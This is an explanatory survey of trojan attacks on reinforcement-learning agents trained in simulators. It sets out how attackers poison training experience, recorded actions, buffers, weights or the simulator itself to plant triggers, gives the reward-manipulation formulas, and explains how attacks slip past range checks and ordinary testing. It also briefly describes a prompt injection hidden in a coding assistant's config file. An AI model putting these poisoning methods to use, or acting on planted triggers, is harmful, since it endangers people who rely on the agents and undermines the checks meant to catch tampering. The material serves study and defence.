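# Trojan attacks on AI agents trained in simulation: how triggers are planted, found, removed and ignored

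## What a trojan in a trained agent is and who can plant one

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model. The model works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wants. Trojans are especially worrying in agents, which are programs that choose one action after another to reach a goal, because an agent may be steering a vehicle or a robot arm when the trigger appears. Developers often train such agents in simulators, where crashes do no physical damage, and they rarely build every part of the training themselves.

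*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot learns in simulation to cross a road junction. It normally waits for a second robot to clear the way, then drives across. When a plus-shaped object comes into its camera's view, it accelerates into the second robot.

### How an agent learns in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. The junction task follows this setup.

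The *state* is the complete description of the simulated world at one instant, here the position and heading of both robots. The agent never receives the state, only an *observation*, here a stack of eight depth-camera images of 84 by 84 pixels, enough to pick up movement. (Many authors write "state" for both.) Its *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, the target speeds of the left and right wheels, so (1, 1) means full speed ahead. The *reward* is the score for a single time step. Rathbun and colleagues rewarded the robot for progress towards the far side and gave it 200 for arriving. They subtracted 5 for each step it spent in the junction before the other robot had crossed, another 5 for each step within 0.6 metres of that robot, and 100 for a collision.

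An agent that chased only the next reward would drive badly, so training aims at the *return*: the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 200 for arriving is worth about 73 to a robot that is 100 steps away.

The *policy* (π) is the trained function from what the agent observes to what it does, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference Q − V measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice in that state. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega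 and colleagues, 2019) attacks a family of algorithms in which training makes actions with a large positive difference more likely. An attacker who can make one action appear to bring a high return whenever the trigger is present therefore doesn't need to change the algorithm, which will learn the trojan the same way it learns everything else.

At each step of the loop, the simulator sends an observation and the policy picks an action. The simulator then works out how the action changes the world and sends the next observation, while either the simulator or the user's own code computes the reward. The training program records all this and periodically uses a batch of records to update the policy. The junction robot went through two million steps.

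A handful of simulators recur in the experiments:

- Atari: console games in which the agent receives screen images and chooses joystick moves.
- MiniGrid: small mazes on a grid, with keys, doors and hazards such as lava.
- MuJoCo: a physics engine for jointed bodies, in which agents learn to run, hop and reach.
- CARLA: a city-driving simulator with traffic, weather, cameras and lidar.
- LIBERO: a suite of object-handling tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction.

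### What the attacker wants, and how researchers measure it

The attacker wants the agent to misbehave when the trigger is present and perform normally when it is absent. Kiourti and colleagues, who to their knowledge built the first trojans in agents of this kind, stated both goals as conditions on expected return. The trojaned policy must score about as well as a normally trained one when the trigger is absent, and should fall as far below that score as possible when it is present. They added a third condition, that the trigger should hardly affect a normally trained policy, because otherwise glare that blinds any camera would count as a trojan.

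An attack is targeted if the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action, the target action, and untargeted if any damaging behaviour, such as random steering, is enough. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines success and stealth for targeted attacks. Here δ(s) is the state s with the trigger inserted, a⁺ is the target action, π⁺ is the trojaned policy and π is the honest policy. Attack success is the average of $\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$, the probability of the target action in triggered states. Stealth is measured by $|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_\pi(s)|$, the gap in value between the two policies on the untampered task, averaged over states. The attacker wants this gap to be as small as possible.

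Researchers measure these by attack success rate and clean return. An exact match is too strict a test for continuous actions such as wheel speeds, so Rathbun and colleagues counted the junction robot's action as a success if each component was within 0.2 of the target. In simulation, the robot had an attack success rate of 92.3% and a clean return of 226.7, compared with 238.4 for a robot trained without the attack.

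A trojan attack can have a high success rate without doing serious harm. If the target action in the Atari game Breakout is to do nothing, obeying it does little damage while the ball is travelling away from the paddle. An agent that obeys the trigger for one step may also recover at the next. A success rate near 100% is good evidence that the attacker controls the action, but measuring damage requires the fall in return or a metric like Kiourti and colleagues' "time to failure", the number of consecutive frames that must carry the trigger before the player loses a life.

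The trigger can also be a sequence of moves by another agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) divides attacks on reinforcement-learning agents into those that use such a sequence and those that alter the observation, typically with a patch of pixels.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose a warehouse operator buys a policy for a delivery cart and tests it for 10,000 episodes. The cart crashes ten times, and the operator is satisfied, because policies without a trojan also crash about once in 1,000 episodes. But this policy has a trojan that makes the cart turn into the shelving whenever an open green umbrella lies on the floor. No test included an umbrella, so the trojan caused none of the crashes and did not lower the return.

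Longer testing helps little. If open green umbrellas appear by chance in one episode in a million, 10,000 episodes have about a 1% chance of including one, and the operator would need about three million episodes to raise that chance to 95%. The log would then contain around 3,000 ordinary crashes and perhaps three umbrella crashes. If the attacker has picked a trigger that the test environment cannot produce, no amount of testing there will reveal it.

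The measure of stealth is also hard for customers to use because it compares the trojaned policy with an equivalent policy without the trojan, which researchers can train but customers usually cannot. A return of 226.7 looks slightly low next to the clean policy's 238.4, but a customer who sees only the 226.7 would probably conclude that the robot can cross a junction.

Image classifiers, where research on neural-network trojans began, had the same blind spot. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added copies of traffic-sign images to the training data, each with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. On unmarked signs, the network with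 the yellow-square trigger averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a trojan, so it would have passed a test on any set of clean images. A trojan can do more harm in an agent because each action changes the next observation, and one bad action can put the agent in a situation its training never prepared it for.

### Two attacks that resemble a trojan

An adversarial example is an input an attacker crafts to fool a model nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for a pattern that works, whereas someone who plants a trojan can choose almost any trigger and train the model to respond to it.

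In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) places adversarial examples at deployment and poisoning in training. It notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. Someone must plant the trojan, and someone must later present the trigger. Some triggers are harder to present than others. Kiourti and colleagues used a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the game screen, and an attacker would need access to a working robot's video feed to show it that patch. For their tests on real robots, Rathbun and colleagues cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. Even with a physical trigger like this, the attacker may control only part of the input. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real robot's policy also takes in auxiliary readings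 that an attacker cannot set.

The difference can be hard to see in a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, notes that a patch which makes a model misclassify could be evidence of either. It also reports that honestly trained models pick up exploitable shortcuts from their data, which it calls natural trojans. The third condition of Kiourti and colleagues separates the cases in principle, since a planted trigger should have no effect on an honestly trained model, but checking this again requires such a model for comparison.

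The other attack that resembles a trojan targets agents built on language models, which read files, web pages and messages as they work. An attacker can leave an instruction in that material for the agent to read. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and lists it separately from poisoning. Reese and colleagues describe a version aimed at AI coding assistants, in which someone uses invisible characters to hide instructions in a shared configuration file, and the assistant then writes insecure code. They discuss this under the heading of backdoors, and it does lie dormant much as a trojan does. But the attack doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so deleting the file ends it, whereas a trojan in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

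### Who could plant one

Four kinds of supplier have the opportunity, with very different access.

| Supplier | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer | Observations, actions, rewards and weights | All of these, within what the customer checks |
| Dataset supplier | The examples it supplies | Those examples and usually their labels, before training starts |
| Simulator developer (through the simulator's code) | The agent's actions and the simulated world | Observations and the way the world responds; rewards only if the simulator computes them |
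| Publisher of pretrained weights | Its own model and training data | The weights, up to the moment of download |

The outsourced trainer is the most powerful attacker. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies the network's architecture and accepts the trained weights if they do well enough on data the trainer has not seen. Before delivering the weights, the trainer can add training examples, change the learning settings or set weights by hand. The "strong attacker" described by Kiourti and colleagues is a more limited trainer, who alters states, actions and rewards but not the architecture or the algorithm.

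People who did not assemble a dataset can still supply some of its data. Some large image collections are lists of files hosted on many separate web domains. Reese and colleagues recount a demonstration that when one of those domains expires, anyone can buy it and serve altered files to everyone who downloads the collection. An agent in a simulator generates most of its own experience, so this route matters mainly for perception models and for the pretrained vision and language models inside newer robot policies.

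Researchers have come to assume that a malicious simulator developer controls less of the training. In 2019 Kiourti and colleagues defined a "weak attacker" who supplies a tampered environment and controls the states and rewards, but not the agent's choice of action. Rathbun and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't control the rewards either, because the robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, and the user's own code often computes the reward from those states. The developer also doesn't know in advance what task a user will set. Such an attacker can still alter the observations and the way the simulator carries out actions, which was enough for the attack on the junction robot.

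A publisher of pretrained weights may have done all of the training or none of it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents an attack that edits a finished policy's weights without using any data, and reports success on six Atari games. The user's main chance to disrupt such a trojan is fine-tuning, which trains a downloaded model further for a new task. *PNAct* (2025) includes users who fine-tune among its possible victims. Early evidence suggests that fine-tuning is weak protection. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, the network correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked signs and 61.6% of marked ones.

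Insiders and intruders can gain any of these positions without being suppliers. Researchers disagree about how much access to assume the attacker has. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) argues that the broad access many papers assume is impractical in real attacks, and studies a supplier who influences the victim only through ordinary interaction during training. So far, the evidence for all of these routes comes from researchers. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that they found no coordinated attack when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scan results are only as reliable as the detectors.

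### Acting during the simulation or afterwards

Attackers who interfere with training also differ in when they act. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun et al.) calls attackers *inner-loop* if they act during an episode and *outer-loop* if they act after it ends. At each step, an inner-loop attacker reads the current state, decides whether to insert the trigger, observes the agent's action and sets the reward. Some inner-loop attacks also replace the action before the simulator executes it. An outer-loop attacker reads the record of the whole episode, chooses which steps to alter, and edits their observations and rewards before the algorithm learns from them. Some algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them; *UNIDOOR* (2025) assumes an attacker who can read and modify that buffer.

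An attacker gains a lot from seeing what happened after an action before setting its reward. Suppose the attacker wants the junction robot to accelerate when it should wait. In the inner loop, the attacker must guess how large a bonus would outweigh the penalties that may follow, while in the outer loop, the attacker can see from the record what followed and size the bonus to fit.

The difficulty of gaining this hindsight depends on what access the attacker already has. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues held that the inner-loop and outer-loop approaches need the same level of access, because in their scenario the attacker has already broken into the machine that runs the training. In the 2026 paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues judged the outer loop much more demanding, since it often means getting malware with direct access to memory onto the victim's computer. The two judgements are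 consistent because they assume different attackers. An intruder on the training machine can reach the stored experience as easily as the simulator, while a simulator developer who has never had access to that machine can use only the inner loop.

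## Planting a trigger by changing the agent's training experience

An agent learns from a record of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. An attacker who can edit that record can teach the agent a second behavior alongside its task. TrojDRL edits a small number of steps and gives each a fixed reward. Fixed rewards work well in simple games but badly in many other tasks, a problem that much of the later work tries to solve.

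### How TrojDRL works

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy network and a value network together. At regular intervals, the attacker stamps the 3-by-3-pixel patch on the latest game frame. If the agent responds to the stamped frame with the target action, the attacker sets the reward for that step to +1, and otherwise to −1. These are the highest and lowest rewards the set-up allows.

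The agent learns the link through the difference Q − V, which researchers call the *advantage*. The algorithm updates the policy's weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \, A(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where η is the size of the learning step. The gradient term is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

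If we ignore later rewards and the agent takes the target action in triggered states with probability p, those states are worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The target action then has an advantage of 2 − 2p, and every other action has an advantage of −2p. At p = 0.2, these advantages are +1.6 and −0.4, so the target action quickly becomes more likely. As p approaches 1, the target action's advantage approaches 0, but the advantage of every other action approaches −2.

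The −1 is as important as the +1 because if every action earned +1 in triggered states, the value network would assign high values to those states and no action would do better than average. The stamped frames come from many different points in the game and share little except the patch, so the policy learns to associate the action with the patch rather than with some arrangement of bricks or aliens.

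The strong attacker makes sure the agent sees both kinds of example by replacing the agent's choice with the target action in half of the stamped states and with another valid action in the other half. The weak attacker has to wait for the agent to try the target action itself, which a learning agent usually does while exploring. In the untargeted variant, the attacker substitutes a random action each time and always gives a reward of +1, which teaches the policy to act at random when the patch is present. In the game Crazy Climber, 80,000 altered states gave each action about 8,900 of these rewarded examples.

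For the targeted attacks, Kiourti and colleagues could get the effect by altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Across the games, the targeted agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. The untargeted attack needed more altered states, and so did smaller patches. In Breakout, the researchers also counted how many frames passed before the player lost a life:

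| Breakout agent | Mean frames to a lost life, patch present | Mean frames, patch absent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Honestly trained | 723 | 613 |

About 20 frames pass between hits of the ball, so a triggered agent tends to miss the next ball or the one after. The differences in the right-hand column mean little, because individual runs varied by several hundred frames. The weak attacker did almost as well as the strong one, so controlling actions helped little here.

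### An agent that learns to lose

In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) planted a trojan without choosing a target action. The paper introduces an open-source toolkit for producing trojaned models in bulk and demonstrates it for reinforcement learning with an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing. The agent reads numbers from the console's memory instead of the screen: the clock, both scores and the positions of the two boxers over four steps. The trigger adds 100 to the memory values and wraps around at 256, so 200 becomes 44. Whenever the trigger is on, the researchers multiply the reward by −1, so the agent gains by being hit.

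The agent trained in ten copies of the game at once, eight clean and two triggered. It took about 21.5 million frames to reach the researchers' goal of more than 50 points in clean games and less than −50 in triggered ones. Over a final 100 games, its average total reward was 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it.

This agent has learned a second objective, which could be more damaging than a single fixed action because the agent can adapt its actions at each step to pursue it. Planting the trojan also took far more tampering, affecting two in ten training environments, compared with one state in 4,000 for TrojDRL. The trigger also scrambles the agent's observations of the ring, which might make a normally trained agent lose too. Karra and colleagues don't report how such an agent scores under the trigger, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the trojan.

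### Why a fixed reward can fail

The calculation above left out later rewards, and in many tasks these matter most. Suppose the trigger appears at a moment when the target action is a bad move. If the agent takes it, the rest of the episode is worth 3, and if the agent takes the best action, the rest is worth 8 (both figures already discounted to the present step). The attacker pays +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else:

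- target action: 1 + 3 = 4
- best action: −1 + 8 = 7

In this example, an agent that maximises its return will ignore the trigger. With fixed rewards of +c and −c, the agent prefers the target action only if 2c is larger than the difference in future return between the two actions. That difference is 5 here, so the attacker needs c above 2.5. The difference is usually small in Breakout, but it can be large in a driving task, where one wrong turn can end the episode.

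Raising c also has drawbacks. Rathbun and colleagues proved in the SleeperNets paper that no fixed c works in every task. They constructed one in which the agent can refuse the target action once, lose c, and then gain c at every later step. With a typical discount factor, refusing is the better choice however large c is. In another, the agent can reach the finish by a fast route or a slow one. The slow route passes through more states, each of which may carry the trigger and its bonus, so the agent learns to take that route even when no trigger is present, and its poor clean performance exposes the trojan.

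The dilemma also shows up in experiments. Rathbun and colleagues used a car-racing game to test a version of TrojDRL that doesn't change the agent's actions. The target action was "turn right", and they measured attack success as the probability that the agent chose it when the trigger was on every frame. With c = 5, the agent kept 96.2% of an unpoisoned agent's return, but the attack success rate was only 18.1%. With c = 10, the success rate rose to 73.0%, but the return fell to 26.6% of an unpoisoned agent's.

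### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

The SleeperNets attack gets around the problem by subtracting the value of whatever comes next. In a triggered state δ(s), where the agent takes action a and arrives in state s′, the altered reward is

$$R'(\delta(s), a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. The second is the discounted value of the rest of the episode. In the example:

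- target action: reward 1 − 3 = −2, then 3 from later play, total 1
- best action: reward 0 − 8 = −8, then 8 from later play, total 0

The totals will be 1 and 0 in every triggered state, however valuable the states that follow are, so the agent has no incentive to account for the consequences of its action there.

This creates a new problem one step earlier. A state that was worth 8 to a good player is now worth at most 1 when the trigger is on it, so the move that led there looks like a mistake. The attacker therefore repairs the reward for that move as well:

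$$R'(s, a, \delta(s')) = R(s, a, s') - \gamma V(\delta(s')) + \gamma V(s')$$

The two added terms subtract the value of the triggered state and add the value the same state would have without the trigger. In the example, there is almost no discounting over one step, so the repair adds about 8 − 1 = 7.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with both changes in place, the value of any policy in a triggered state equals the probability that it takes the target action, so only a policy that always takes that action is optimal there. They also proved that the value of any policy in a clean state is the same as in the honest task, so the best policies for the honest task are still the best in clean states. A training algorithm that finds an optimal policy will therefore satisfy both of the attacker's aims.

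The proof assumes that triggered states never occur in the normal task and that the attacker knows V exactly. It also describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. In practice, the attacker waits for an episode to finish, picks a random share of its steps, inserts the trigger, and estimates V by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. SleeperNets needs the outer loop because this estimate requires a finished episode. The practical version sets the reward to ±c minus a fraction α of the estimated future reward, which lets the attacker balance the attack's strength against the size of the reward change.

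Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on two Atari games, car racing, a motorway-merging task, a small robot car and a bitcoin-trading simulation. It had an average success rate of 100% on all six, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. The TrojDRL variant had a success rate of 57.2% on the merging task. The attacker altered at most 0.5% of observations, and could often alter far fewer by poisoning only when the success rate fell below 100%.

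Each figure is a three-run average for the best of several settings. On the merging task with α = 1, lowering c from 10 to 5 cut success from 99.3% to 33.5%. The attack also reached full success on that task with c = 40 and α = 0, which removes the cancellation from the triggered step. Some of the improvement must therefore come from editing after the episode and repairing the previous reward, not from the cancellation, which is the formula's best-known term.

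### Q-Incept: rewriting what the agent did

SleeperNets can be detected because it produces rewards outside a task's normal range, such as −8 where rewards run from 0 to 1. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) criticized their own earlier work for this in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally run from 0 to 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for values outside the range would catch them with no false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed interval, which would stop both attacks even if nobody suspected a trojan.

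In the running example, clipping to the range 0 to 1 turns TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 into 1 and 0. The target action is then worth 4 and the best action 8. SleeperNets' rewards of −2 and −8 both become 0, which makes the target action worth 3 and the best action 8. The agent ignores the trigger in both cases.

Q-Incept changes the recorded action instead. The attacker searches a finished episode for a step where the agent made a good move, say the one followed by a future worth 8. The attacker then inserts the trigger into the recorded observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action, and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far, which is 1. In the altered record, the agent saw the trigger, took the target action and went on to earn 1 + 8 = 9. If the best action were recorded truthfully with the lowest reward, the total would be only 8. When the trained agent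 sees the trigger, it takes the target action because it has learned to value it at 9, but it gets the future worth 3.

TrojDRL's strong attacker also changes actions, but it does so while the game is running, whereas Q-Incept's false actions never happen in the game. When TrojDRL's attacker forces the agent to take the target action, the game continues from that action, and the record correctly shows a future worth 3. Rathbun and colleagues proved that forcing actions this way does not raise the target action's value.

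To find good moves, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's clean experience to estimate Q, then compares each action's estimated value with what the policy would earn on average. The attacker is more likely to choose steps where the difference is large in either direction. Good moves get the false label, while bad moves keep their true label and receive the lowest allowed reward, so that disobeying the trigger appears to lead to low reward. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier, as in SleeperNets, but keeps it within the allowed range.

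The theory covers an idealised attacker who knows the best action in every state. For that attacker, the target action is optimal in every triggered state, the best clean policies stay the best, and rewards remain within the honest range. The experiments tested how well the estimated version does when every attack has to respect the range. Each success rate below is an average over five training runs:

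| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Computer-network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout is the exception, and it is also one of the games for which TrojDRL became known. On the network-defence task, the success rate stayed below 5% without the false action labels, which is good evidence that the relabelling accounts for most of the attack's success.

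The merging task was the hardest to attack. Agents learn it quickly, which leaves the attacker little time to estimate Q. With a Q-network trained in advance, the attacker's success rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Training the attacker's Q-network also slows the simulation. On one desktop machine, it ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets, a difference that might be noticed by a victim who knows how fast training should run.

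In two of the seven tasks, the trigger was an extra number that the researchers appended to the observation and set to 1 when the trigger was on. This is a clean way to compare poisoning methods, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could present the trigger to a deployed agent. Later attacks use triggers made from events that the environment itself can produce.

### Choosing which steps and features to alter

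The attacks so far mostly alter steps at random or at regular intervals, and use a hand-drawn trigger. Both choices could be improved.

BadRL, published by Cui and colleagues in 2023, concentrates on the steps where the target action would do the most harm. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper about protecting AI programs that manage mobile networks, re-implements BadRL with an attacker that alters a step if the best action's Q-value exceeds the target action's by at least some threshold. In the running example the difference is 5, so with a threshold of 4 the attacker would alter that step.

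But the same difference determines how hard the behaviour is to teach, because BadRL uses fixed rewards, which have to outweigh it. The rule therefore selects the steps where fixed rewards are most likely to fail, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest this explains its weak results. In the SleeperNets experiments, a version of BadRL with a hand-drawn trigger had a success rate of 99.3% on Breakout, 47.2% on Q\*bert and 0.2% on motorway merging. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the full version also optimises the trigger's appearance, which its creators found helped in Atari games when they could alter few steps.

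*ORAN-DEFEND* uses the name SleeperNets for an attack that differs from the original. Its version gives a blend of fixed rewards over a run of consecutive steps and has no term to cancel out future rewards. A defence that stops this version hasn't necessarily been tested against the original.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, optimise the trigger in three stages. They first leave the agent alone until it has learned its task, and begin the attack once a statistical test finds no significant difference between its recent scores and slightly older ones. The delay matters because, when they attacked a simulated hopping robot from the start, the attack's success rate rose quickly but the robot never learned to hop.

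The attackers then choose which feature of the observation to alter, such as a joint angle or a speed. They score each feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of its average contribution to the policy's output across many combinations of the other features. They then adjust the chosen feature's value step by step to make the target action more likely, staying within the limits of the environment. With one common training algorithm, the attack's success rate reached 98.3% on the hopping robot and 97.1% on a pendulum. When the trigger was absent, performance was close to that of a normally trained agent.

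Optimising a trigger this way can select a feature value that already pushes an untampered policy towards the target action, which makes the trigger partly an adversarial example. High success rates then overstate the trojan's effect, unless the researchers also measure how an untampered agent responds to the same trigger.

SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes nearly the opposite choice, hiding the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive, where a change is hard to notice. It picks steps by the return still to come and by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the agent predicted for a step and the value suggested by the reward and the next state. The attack also limits how far its altered rewards can shift the estimated values and the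 overall return. The paper reports success rates near 100% on 12 Atari games.

TooBadRL's preference for influential features and SpecDRL's for insensitive ones can both make sense. An influential feature makes it easier to teach the agent the attacker's response, while an insensitive one makes the trigger less conspicuous but relies more on the altered rewards. The two papers test on different kinds of task, so comparing their success rates can't show which choice is better.

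### Poisoned datasets, components and weights

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of someone else's experience, such as logs from human drivers or an older controller, and never explores. Li and colleagues cite BAFFLE as the leading example of a trojan attack in this setting. It poisons a small fraction of the dataset and causes a large loss of performance. A dataset supplier can write any observation, action and reward into the examples, and so can easily produce the false labels that Q-Incept has to insert into a running system. The supplier doesn't need to break into anything, but can't adjust the data to the agent's progress.

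Vyas and colleagues argue in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that research has concentrated on attackers with excessive privileges and neglected the supply chain. Their attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the component that stores fresh experience until the algorithm learns from it. Developers commonly take such components from a shared software library, so victims would install the tampered buffer themselves. It would then have access to the same records that an outer-loop attacker edits.

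Their other attack, InfrectroRL, edits a finished policy's weights without using any data, so checks on rewards or stored episodes can't detect it. The paper reports that both attacks beat earlier ones on its six Atari games. *Plan2Cleanse* classifies both as post-training attacks, which fits InfrectroRL but not TrojanentRL, since the rollout buffer it relies on is used only during training.

### How much access each attack needs

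| Attack | What the attacker must see | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Each observation and action as it happens | Observations and rewards; also actions in the strong version |
| SleeperNets | Whole episodes | Observations and rewards |
| Q-Incept | Whole episodes | Observations, recorded actions, and rewards within the normal range |
| BadRL | The victim's whole task, and the policy's gradients if optimising the trigger | Observations and rewards; actions in stronger versions |
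| TooBadRL | How the task works and how well the agent is doing | Observations, and rewards or actions |
| SpecDRL | Whole episodes, to know the return still to come | Observations and rewards |
| BAFFLE | The dataset | A small part of the dataset |
| TrojanentRL | Experience passing through the buffer | Stored experience |
| InfrectroRL | The finished weights | The weights |

BadRL requires the attacker to train a Q-network on the victim's task before the attack begins. Rathbun and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to be able to do this when the task is proprietary. They also object to forcing actions during an episode, because it requires more access, makes the attack easier to detect and is unnecessary. TooBadRL assumes less knowledge of the training algorithm, but its last stage needs gradients from a policy. An attacker who can't see the victim's network would have to use a substitute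 policy and hope that the trigger also works on the victim.

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both need an attacker who is already inside the training machine, although they look modest in the table. Someone with that much access could often do something simpler, such as replacing the finished weights. An attacker might still prefer to poison the experience because it might go unnoticed when someone inspects the code and the final files, and because the attacker may have reached only one part of the system. Critics who find even this unrealistic have looked for attacks that need less control. Daze, the attack on the junction robot, needs no access to rewards.

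Rathbun and colleagues recommend that developers isolate their training systems from outsiders. This would help against an intruder who edits episodes, but a tampered buffer arrives with the developer's own software, so it would already be inside the isolated system.

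## Planting a trigger through the simulator itself

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all set the agent's rewards, which a simulator's developer usually can't do because the user's own program computes them. Without access to the rewards, an attacker can't change them to reinforce the target action or read them to tell good moves from bad ones, as Q-Incept must. Rathbun and colleagues designed their attack, Daze, to work without this access, using only the developer's control over what the agent sees and which actions the simulator carries out.

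### How Daze works

An agent does worse at almost any task when someone replaces its actions with random ones. A developer who knows nothing about the task can therefore punish the agent by temporarily taking away its control.

On most steps, a simulator with Daze works normally. Occasionally, with a small probability that the attacker sets, it adds the trigger to the observation and checks the agent's next action:

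- If the action matches the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It sends the same scene again without the trigger, and the agent chooses as if the trigger had never appeared.
- If the action doesn't match, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for several steps and executes random actions instead. During these steps the agent is "dazed", and its observations carry a second mark, such as added noise, that differs from the trigger.

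Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step under its own control and 0.2 points a step under random actions, and a daze lasts eight steps. Over those steps, an agent that obeys the trigger earns 8 points and one that disobeys earns 1.6, so disobeying loses the agent 6.4 points. The user's own reward code correctly applies this penalty, because the agent did perform badly in the simulated world. The loss may be larger if the random actions leave the agent somewhere it can't recover from.

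An agent that takes the target action in a triggered state loses at most one step to idling. In the previous section's running example, the target action led to a future worth 3 and the best action to a future worth 8, so the attacker's rewards had to make up a difference of 5. Daze doesn't need to make up any difference, because the simulator never executes the target action in a triggered state and an agent that chooses it still gets the future worth 8. The junction robot can't learn that accelerating at the sight of the plus shape causes a crash, because the simulator discards that command during training, whereas a real robot would execute it.

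An agent that controls wheel speeds will almost never hit the target exactly, so Daze makes the punishment proportional to the miss. The number of random steps is

$$\lceil k \cdot \max_i |a_i - a^+_i| \rceil$$

where the maximum is the largest gap between any component of the action and the same component of the target, and k is a constant that Rathbun and colleagues set to 8. The junction robot's target is (1, 1). If it chooses (0.5, 0.9), it misses by 0.5 and loses control for four steps. If it stands still, it loses control for eight, and if it reverses at full speed, for sixteen. Each small move towards the target shortens the daze, which tells the learning algorithm which way to go. In a game with a short list of moves, every wrong move counts as a miss of 1 and costs eight random steps.

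### What the attack assumes and what it guarantees

The proofs need one assumption about the user's task. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U(A)}\, Q_\pi(s, a')$$

The right-hand side is the expected return if the agent picks one action uniformly at random and then goes back to its policy. The assumption is that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. This means choosing at random is never part of the best way to do the task.

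This assumption fails in some states of some tasks. If an agent comes to a fork with two equally long routes, for example, choosing at random does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work, because a dazed agent will usually reach other states where random actions do harm. They treat the assumption as sufficient but not strictly necessary, and they didn't check whether it held in their experiments.

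They prove that any policy optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state, and that any such policy is also optimal for the honest task when the trigger is absent.

Both follow from comparing returns. An agent that always obeys the trigger is never dazed, so it can earn as much in the tampered simulator as the best policy earns in an untampered one. An agent that sometimes disobeys will sometimes act at random, which by assumption lowers its return, so its policy can't be optimal. When the trigger is absent, the obedient agent faces the original task, so it must also do that task as well as possible to earn the highest return.

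As with SleeperNets, the theorems describe the best policy and don't guarantee that training will find it. In the theorems for tasks with continuous actions, any action close enough to the target counts as a match. The assumption is least useful early in training, when the agent acts little better than chance. A beginner that earns 0.3 points a step loses 0.8 points in an eight-step daze, compared with 6.4 for the skilled agent. The penalty grows as the agent improves, so the agent would probably learn the trojan only after it has learned part of its task.

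### Results in simulation

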